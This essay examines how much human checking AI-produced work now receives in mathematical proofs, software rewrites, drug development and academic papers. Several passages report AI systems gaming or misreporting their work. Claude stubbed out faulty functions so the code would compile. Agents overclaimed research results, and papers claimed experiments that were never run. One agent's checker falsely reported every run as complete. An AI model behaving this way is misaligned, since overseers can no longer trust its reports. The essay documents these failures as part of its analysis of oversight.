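People still have to confirm that a Lean statement matches the theorem they had in mind. This is easier for a Millennium problem than for most theorems, because there is an official description to compare it with. Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem. It gives four statements, and proving any one of them would solve the problem.

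| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | Repeating in all directions | None | Same as A |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Allowed | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Repeating in all directions | Allowed | Same as C |

OpenAI's system proved C and D. Statements A and B could also be true, since they concern a fluid with no external force acting on it. Perhaps every unforced flow stays smooth, and only a specially designed force can make a flow blow up.

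The way the force is obtained helps explain the objection to it. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever is left over. The equation then holds automatically, but the force normally becomes infinite too, and the Clay rules require it to stay smooth. OpenAI's agents found a flow for which the force stays smooth.

Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. At time s before the blow-up, the speed near the centre is slightly more than 1/√s, up to a constant, and the volume of the fast core is roughly s^(3/2). Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so the energy of the core is roughly √s, which shrinks to zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

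By itself, this vortex would need a force that is far too rough. Lei and Ren explain that the construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses in a ring around the core, and that the pulses' average effect on the momentum cancels the rough part. The pulses introduce smaller errors, which further pulses and adjustments reduce, and this process repeats infinitely. The force is what remains, and it is smooth up to and through the moment of blow-up.

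Many specialists find it unnatural to use an outside force to make a fluid blow up. Most groups had been trying to make one blow up through its own motion. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, published in Scientific American on 21 September, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the Clay problem settled but "the most important problem" unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who developed the forcing approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends it by arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force.

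Ten days after the announcement, Constantin and colleagues showed that a blow-up like OpenAI's can't happen if the force is real-analytic. A real-analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere. So unlike OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not real-analytic, it can't be exactly zero in one region and non-zero in the next. Zero force and uniform gravity are both real-analytic. If the force is real-analytic, so is the velocity at every moment before the blow-up. OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric about its axis near the centre, so if it were real-analytic it would have to be symmetric everywhere. Constantin and colleagues proved that a symmetric flow whose speed and gradients grow no faster than those in OpenAI's construction never blows up.

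The theorem rules out constructions that combine exact symmetry near the centre with those particular limits on growth. It leaves open whether a flow without one of these features could blow up without an external force, so it is narrower than Howlett's reading, which is that OpenAI's method can never answer the unforced question.

The dispute arises from the problem's official wording from 2000, which permitted an answer that few specialists were looking for, and not from a mistake in the Lean files. OpenAI named statements C and D in its announcement and described the force openly. Fefferman, who wrote the official text, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. The Next Web suspected that OpenAI had declined to claim the prize because it doubted that the result qualified, but the company gave no such reason, and Silvestre's verdict on the Clay problem counts against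 that explanation. A specialist who had read the proof in advance could have told OpenAI that few in the field were looking for this kind of answer. The company might then have written a more modest announcement, but the theorem would have been the same.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists' main complaint is about understanding rather than errors in AI proofs. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could ruin the conditions that new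 ideas need to develop.

Mathematicians read a proof both to find errors and to learn why a theorem is true. The proof checker Lean can do most of the error checking, but it doesn't help with understanding. A company that wants to demonstrate its model only needs the proof checked for errors, so it can skip human reading. This hurts people who hope to use the proof's ideas, because they need that understanding.

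Terence Tao, who signed the declaration, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). On 3 September, before OpenAI had announced anything, he described how a company with enormous computing power might solve Navier–Stokes out of public view and add almost nothing to mathematics (summarised in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). He has since warned that researchers may stop sharing promising work if companies spend millions of dollars chasing rumours (reported by Stuff). That would weaken another check, because colleagues who hear about unfinished work often spot its mistakes.

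Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, which includes himself, that their temperament is wrong, and he feared that the profession would split into camps. He discloses that OpenAI gives him early access to some of its models but has never paid him.

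Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects the complaint more firmly. In his reply on Proofs and Prompts, he argues that the idea of a valid proof has always changed, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proof. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

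The history of that classification supports Nguyen on errors. Specialists declared it complete in the early 1980s but closed a serious gap only in 2004, and a Lean check would have exposed the gap. The example supports him less well on understanding, because each part of the classification had human authors who could explain it, whereas a company can now publish a proof that no person has ever followed. Nguyen also works for one of the competitors.

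In the second reply on the same site, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, calls it naive to complain that companies have commercial goals. Universities have long hired and promoted mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, he writes, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming good at producing results. His point helps explain why the declaration's call for companies to value understanding has had little visible effect on them. Employers and journals still give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first, and much less to Lei and Ren for their 280 pages.

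### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

The next big release came from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains, roughly, the polynomials that can be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a broader class, and its best-known member is the permanent. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc, and the determinant is ad − bc. There is a fast way to compute the determinant of a large table, but Valiant's conjecture implies that there is none for the permanent, at least for ordinary numbers. The conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

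Late on 23 November 2026, Anthropic posted a 70-page proof of VP ≠ VNP, listing its AI model Claude as the sole author, along with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the company's researchers helped with the presentation and that Anthropic said in the release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. According to a timeline in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean.

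OpenAI had needed 17 hours just to formalise its Navier–Stokes proof, so it had probably finished this one before Anthropic's appeared. If so, it either chose the same evening by coincidence or brought its release forward. If it brought the release forward, Anthropic's decision to publish before people had read its proof also took away whatever time OpenAI had planned for people to read its own.

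Neither company lowered the standard for correctness, since both supplied a Lean proof, which tests the reasoning more strictly than a referee's reading does. Anthropic also told readers which check was missing, which OpenAI had not done in September. Physical Superintelligence waited for four experts to read its proof before announcing it that September, but it was an unknown startup and needed their endorsement more.

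People still have to confirm that the Lean theorem is Valiant's conjecture. If the definition of VP in the files included too few polynomials, the theorem would be easier to prove and would not answer Valiant's question, but Lean would still accept it. Having two versions helps because the same mistake would have to occur in both, although that could happen if both companies took a faulty definition from a shared library. According to the newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026), no mathematician had fully checked Anthropic's proof by hand two days after its release. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur had already judged that the advance went far beyond earlier techniques.

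An example with invented numbers shows why a company would keep using Lean but stop waiting for experts to read its proofs. Suppose 10% of an AI system's proofs are wrong, the company loses 20 points when an error is exposed, and expert readers catch 80% of errors. The reading then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 points per proof. Suppose also that publishing first gains the company 10 points, and that waiting for the readers gives a rival a 10% chance of publishing first. Waiting loses an average of 1 point, which is less than the reading saves, so the company waits. If Lean removes every error except misstated theorems, which make up 1% of all the system's proofs, the reading saves only 0.16 points and the company publishes immediately.

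The result depends on that 1%. If it were 22%, the share of papers with mistakes in Browning and colleagues' hand-made Lean translations, the reading would be worth 3.5, and skipping it would be a bad decision. But to guard against a misstated theorem, a company's experts only need to read the statement and its definitions, which takes far less time than reading 70 pages. For a famous conjecture, outsiders will do this for free within days.

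Obscure results don't attract such volunteers. According to Aaronson, some of the 372 results OpenAI released in October had no Lean certificate. The company released those without a human reading or a formal proof, a lower standard than it had applied to Navier–Stokes a month earlier.

Checking such results falls largely on journals, whose editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told the magazine that AI can be extremely helpful but that the benefits are getting small beside "the huge mess around it". If every author had to attach a Lean file, editors could stop searching for faulty steps, but they would still have to check whether the result is new, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in October 2025.

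## Established companies: less human review of software, continued trials for drugs

Most companies check their software by running tests and having programmers read one another's changes before adding them to a product. Few write formal proofs. AI now writes code much faster than anyone can read it, so some companies have begun to give up reading it line by line. Drug makers likewise have more AI-designed molecules than they can test, but they still put the ones they select through full clinical trials. The two industries differ mainly in how long it takes to discover a mistake and how much the mistake harms the company itself.

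### How Anthropic checked a million lines of code

Bun is a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do this by hand, and says that in practice the team would never have done it. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

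The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at an assumed 300 lines an hour would take one person about 3,400 hours, more than half the labour Sumner thinks the AI saved. He relied mostly on automated checks instead.

The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them in parallel. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, or nothing. At one point Claude removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, much as Sakana's system had exploited its scoring program. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner, who had been reading the output, added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

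Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. They saw the changed lines but none of the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. In one case the new code compiled and looked plausible, but it released a block of memory immediately after passing it to another library, which was to close it later. The library would have used the memory after it was released and then released it a second time. Sumner doesn't say what share of errors the reviewers missed, and since they were the same model as the author, they may have had some of the same blind spots.

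Bun's existing tests gave more independent evidence. Programmers had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the tests worked on the new version unchanged. The 60,624 tests on Linux compared actual and expected results nearly 1.4 million times. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six versions of Linux, macOS and Windows that Bun supports. He also made sure the tests were really running.

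Sumner narrowed human review to a sample of the code. He compared much of the old and new code side by side, and used part of this review to check that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

### The faults that got through

In June, Anthropic switched its coding tool, Claude Code, to the new version, trying it on customers before a full release. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices, although Bun had so far offered it only as a preview. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the switch.

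By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, programmers often add a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Zig always carries out the instructions inside such a line, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose leaves them out of the finished product. One of these lines also did necessary work, so the feature that depended on it worked in the developers' version but broke in the users' version.

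Another fault came from a placeholder that Claude left in the code. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Someone reading the code who knew what the number was for might have caught this easily, but a test would have missed it unless someone had thought to try several hundred thousand filenames.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of about 780,000 lines, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. But the count covers only faults that someone noticed in the first two months. After accepting the code, Sumner's team kept looking for more faults and ran 11 rounds of AI security review. An automated tester also fed Bun's text-processing code about 100 billion inputs. That testing led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

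A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the new program should do what the old one did, and Bun's programmers had spent years writing tests for the old one. A company with a new scientific finding has no earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic had an extra reason to take the risk, because a successful rewrite advertises the model it sells.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, handled a similar job more cautiously when it moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. The rewrite put 800,000 lines of code into production. According to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), the company could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the work to one engineer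 and $120,000 worth of AI use.

GitHub's work took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub divided the work into 128 sets of changes and used automated tests and human review. Old and new code ran together while the company continued to release updates. If a release introduced a fault, programmers could look for the cause in a fairly small set of recent changes, whereas Bun's team had replaced everything at once.

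Even so, GitHub's reviewers may not have read every line closely. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing 800,000 lines takes about 2,700 hours. One full-time employee works about 580 hours in 14.5 weeks, so the company would have needed four or five people doing nothing else. Human reviewers probably check AI-written code less closely than they used to check a few hundred lines that a colleague had spent a week writing.

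*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among other companies rewriting large parts of their products. In software, a mistake often does little direct harm because the company can send out a correction within hours, and this raises the break-even error rate. A fault that silently corrupts data or lets in an attacker does more harm and may stay hidden much longer.

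### Why AI companies may trust AI research early

The companies that build AI also use it to look for better ways of building AI. They have reason to accept its findings sooner than other institutions would, because they can test many findings quickly, they gain a great deal from speed, and outsiders rarely learn about their mistakes.

If an AI agent proposes a new training method, the company can train a small model with it and measure the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a test of this kind for the research group Epoch AI. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. The article's subtitle says that AI can't yet automate this research "but it will claim otherwise". A company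 that trusted its agents' reports would therefore be misled, but it would soon discover the error if it ran the experiment.

Some errors take longer to appear. A training method might raise test scores while making a model less honest in situations the tests don't cover. The company might then use that model to help train the next one before anyone notices. Fast feedback is a good reason to skip other checks only if the experiment measures what the company cares about, as Sakana learned from its speed tests.

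The gain from faster research is hard to measure, but it looks large. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Even at the lower figures, a company that adds a month of checking to each research cycle could fall behind a rival that does not.

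Outsiders would have trouble seeing which checks a company had dropped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. That is a normal commercial reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But if a group with unusual access can't publish most of its best evidence, the public has little chance of tracing a flawed model back to a finding that nobody checked.

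### What the companies say they still check

So far, the companies report that people remain closely involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to release a model.

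Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to the news site Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

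The 88% figure doesn't measure how much code Google checks. An engineer may steer an agent without reading what it writes, or may read a change that the agent made alone. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code and that human developers then review it. If they review all of it, they also check the remaining 12% of changes, but later in the process.

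People may also stay involved because the agents still need help. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, without human help, its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. At these failure rates, a company needs people to get the work done, so their presence is weak evidence that it would keep them as a safeguard once the agents rarely failed.

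Anthropic has made one commitment that does slow it down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on 30 November 2026. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit on self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay also revealed a delay in training the company's next model.

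The two-week wait gives Anthropic's staff time to find problems in a new model before they rely on its research. It does not require them to check any particular finding, and once it ends they can use the model as freely as before. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

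Anthropic probably loses little from the wait too. Suppose it trains a new frontier model every three months, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose the extra 20% for about 15% of the time, or around 3% of their output. A company in a close race might still resent losing 3%, so the wait is some evidence that AI companies don't always take the fastest route. It is only weak evidence of what they would do if a check delayed them by months.

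### What a wrong finding costs a drug maker

If a drug company chooses the wrong biological target, it may spend years, at its own expense, designing a molecule and testing its safety before a trial shows that patients don't improve. The American trade association BIO estimated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that 7.9% of drug candidates entering human trials reach approval, and that successful ones take 10.5 years on average.

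Mistakes can be even more expensive after approval. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Three years later the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits. The feedback took five years to arrive, but the lawsuits made Merck bear part of the patients' losses.

Early checks are cheap compared with the losses they prevent. Suppose repeating a laboratory finding costs $1 million and catches 80% of errors, while building a drug programme on a wrong finding wastes $50 million. Skipping the check saves the company money only if fewer than 2.5% of findings are wrong.

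Two companies found that the real share was far higher, long before AI was producing hypotheses. At Bayer, Florian Prinz, Thomas Schlange and Khusru Asadullah reviewed 67 of the company's projects, most of them on cancer, for *Believe it or not* (2011). Each project had started from published research that Bayer's scientists then tried to confirm. The published data fully matched their own in only 20–25% of projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the project or ended it.

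Amgen's results were worse. Glenn Begley, its former head of cancer research, and Lee Ellis reported in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012) that the company's scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When an attempt failed, they contacted the original researchers, exchanged materials with them and sometimes repeated the experiment under their direction. Some of the papers they could not confirm had already inspired hundreds of further publications, and some had led to trials in patients.

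These figures don't give the error rate of all science. Amgen chose papers that reported something new, which are more likely to be wrong than papers that confirm earlier work. Neither company named the papers it had tested, so other scientists couldn't check its results. Some of the failures may have been the companies' own mistakes, but they were investing their own money and had little reason to reject a good drug target. Their experience suggests that a drug maker would treat an AI system's hypotheses like a university's, and repeat the important experiments before spending much on them.

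### An AI-designed drug still needs patients

Insilico Medicine used AI to shorten two steps in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. One AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and another designed molecules to block it. Insilico, founded in 2014, is much younger than Bayer or Amgen, but it must satisfy the same regulators.

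Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to selecting a molecule for formal safety testing. The company says this usually takes 12 to 18 months across its programmes, compared with two and a half to four years traditionally, and that it makes and tests between 60 and 200 molecules before selecting one. AI predictions replace many of the experiments that chemists once used to rule out poor candidates. The selected molecule still goes through laboratory and safety tests, so the predictions mainly replace tests on molecules that the company never makes. If the predictions are bad, the company loses a good drug or pays for a failed trial.

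*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-stage trial of rentosertib in China. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Adverse events occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on the placebo, 13 of the 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of the 18 on each of the other two doses. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

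The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. The average change was +98.4 millilitres at the highest once-daily dose (uncertainty range 10.9 to 185.9) and −20.3 millilitres on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). From these figures, the difference is roughly 119 millilitres. The result is promising but could be due to chance, because the plausible range for that difference is wide, at about −11 to 248.

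Only a larger and longer trial can settle the matter. The two final trials of nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease, followed 1,066 patients for a year. Insilico's AI systems may have saved a year or two in the laboratory, but they can't shorten a trial that has to track how quickly patients' lungs deteriorate.

The United States has become more flexible about the tests that come before human trials. In December 2022 Congress removed a legal requirement for animal testing and allowed companies to submit evidence from cell cultures and computer models instead. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some antibody drugs. These changes let a company replace one check with another, which may be weaker or stronger depending on how well it predicts effects in people.

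Human trials remain the main barrier. American law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA traditionally asked for two such trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. Drug makers have sometimes defended this barrier. In 2020, nine of them pledged not to seek approval for a COVID-19 vaccine until they had supporting results from a large trial.

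The FDA cares much less about how a company found its molecule. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness and quality, but explicitly excludes drug discovery. A company may therefore choose a molecule based only on an AI system's recommendation, at its own expense, as long as it tests the molecule properly before applying to sell it.

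## Academic labs: AI-written papers and invented references

A university laboratory that publishes a wrong finding rarely pays for the work that others build on it, whereas a drug maker that picks the wrong molecule pays for the failed trial. No regulator makes the laboratory run another test before publishing. Academic science relies on co-authors, referees and editors to catch mistakes. Their checks have weakened since 2023, although no university or journal announced that it would check less.

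The clearest sign that some labs aren't checking AI-written papers is the spread of references to papers that don't exist. A language model asked for sources may invent some, with plausible titles, real researchers' names and believable dates. Few errors in science are easier to catch, since looking up a title takes about a minute.

### Invented references in medical papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes their method. The papers appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of medical articles, and contained 125.6 million references. The team's automated system checked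 the 97.1 million that had an identification number from PubMed, a medical index. If a reference didn't match the PubMed entry under its number, the system searched for it in PubMed and three other databases, and counted it as invented only if none contained it.

The system found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold, from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Press reports of a rise of more than twelvefold refer instead to the number of invented references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 56.9.

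The letter can't establish that AI caused the increase. It also mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. But the rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* points out that this timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, given the months between submission and publication.

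By the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Some of those papers were only weeks old, and many publishers probably didn't know about the problem. The figure is therefore better evidence that nobody was checking than that publishers refuse to correct mistakes, although Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking."

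An invented reference doesn't make a paper's findings wrong. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, though in one paper 18 of 30 references were fake. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Topaz told Retraction Watch many of the invented references were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked what an AI tool gave them. But each one got past every author, referee and editor who handled the paper. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

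### A much higher estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from four archives and reached a far larger total. They did not try to prove that any particular reference was fake. They searched for each title in large databases and tracked the share they could not find. Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because of odd formatting, but that share was steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat the increase since then as the work of AI. These are their estimates for August 2025:

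| Archive | Main content | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Unrefereed papers in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Unrefereed papers in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Unrefereed papers in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published medical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For the whole of 2025 they estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives.

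The two studies disagree about medical papers. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have 51 references on average, so 0.27% works out at nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate in the *Lancet* letter for the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team excluded every reference without a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so this would exclude most references to such papers. The higher estimate may also include some real papers whose titles an AI tool garbled. Both studies find the same sharp rise from mid-2024.

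Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references get past existing checks. About 79% of those in papers submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers then tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with untraceable references that were later published in medical journals. About 85% of the invented references were still there after peer review.

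Most of the growth in untraceable references came from papers with only a small share of them, so a few careless authors do not explain the pattern. Authors who cited invented work had published much less than their peers before 2023, but by 2025 they were publishing at about the same rate. The highest-impact journals had the fewest invented references and the lowest-impact journals had the most, with no clear trend in between.

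The mistakes also make future checks harder. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, creates an entry for a paper when other papers cite it, even if nobody can find the paper. An author who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed. The number of such entries has grown quickly since 2024.

### The AI paper that passed peer review

In March 2025, a month after withdrawing its claims about faster computer code, Sakana AI announced that a paper produced entirely by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review. Lu, Lu and colleagues published the full account in *Nature* a year later, as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). The system proposes an idea, searches the literature for similar work, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers'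 permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as planned, because researchers had not yet agreed whether to publish AI-written work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers skipped a final stage at which they could still have rejected the paper. It also reports that the system made "embarrassing citation errors", such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

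The test set a low bar. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. People also picked the most promising work at each stage and made sure the code ran. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Still, reviewers who had been warned about AI papers gave one a passing score, and the system used models that are now well over a year old.

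The project also produced an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues say performs about as well as people. They compared its verdicts on ICLR papers with the conference's decisions. Their figures for human reviewers come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers. On the most recent test, the AI and human reviewers were each right 66% of the time, averaged over good and bad papers. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that should have been rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. It rejected 17% of the papers that should have been accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. A conference that replaced people with this system would reject fewer good papers but accept about three times as many bad ones.

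### What AI agents write when nobody is watching

A referee normally sees a finished paper but not the work behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Into the Unknown*. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents then each attempted all 15 projects, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. An AI judge compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs.

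None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these faults.

Under this strict test, a single fault was enough to fail a paper. But even if papers could fail up to a tenth of the integrity items, 104 of the 135 would still fail. The newer models did much better. Every paper by Claude Opus 5 failed the strict test, while 4 of the 15 by its successor, Opus 5.5, passed. So did 6 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 by GPT-6 Astra, which judged all the papers, including its own.

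Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 of the projects and found that the agents had judged their own work too leniently in 58. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had finished, but this program checked against the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. A laboratory head who asked the agent whether it had done all the experiments would have got the same wrong answer.

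In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers through the same project's published files to find out what kind of errors these were. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. The agents had mostly attached real results to the wrong claims instead of making results up. These errors are harder to find, because a simple search for the number in the files would accept about nine in ten of them.

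Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had another company's model rejudge 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The figure of 114 therefore depends partly on the judge, and the true number of seriously flawed papers could be lower.

Peer review is badly placed to catch these errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of two AI research systems in which an auditor detected hidden flaws with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% with the code and logs as well. It also cites a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers about experiments that never took place.

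*FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers. Its developers posted some of them on arXiv after what they call "minimal human integrity review", which left the system's ideas, experiments and results unchanged.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

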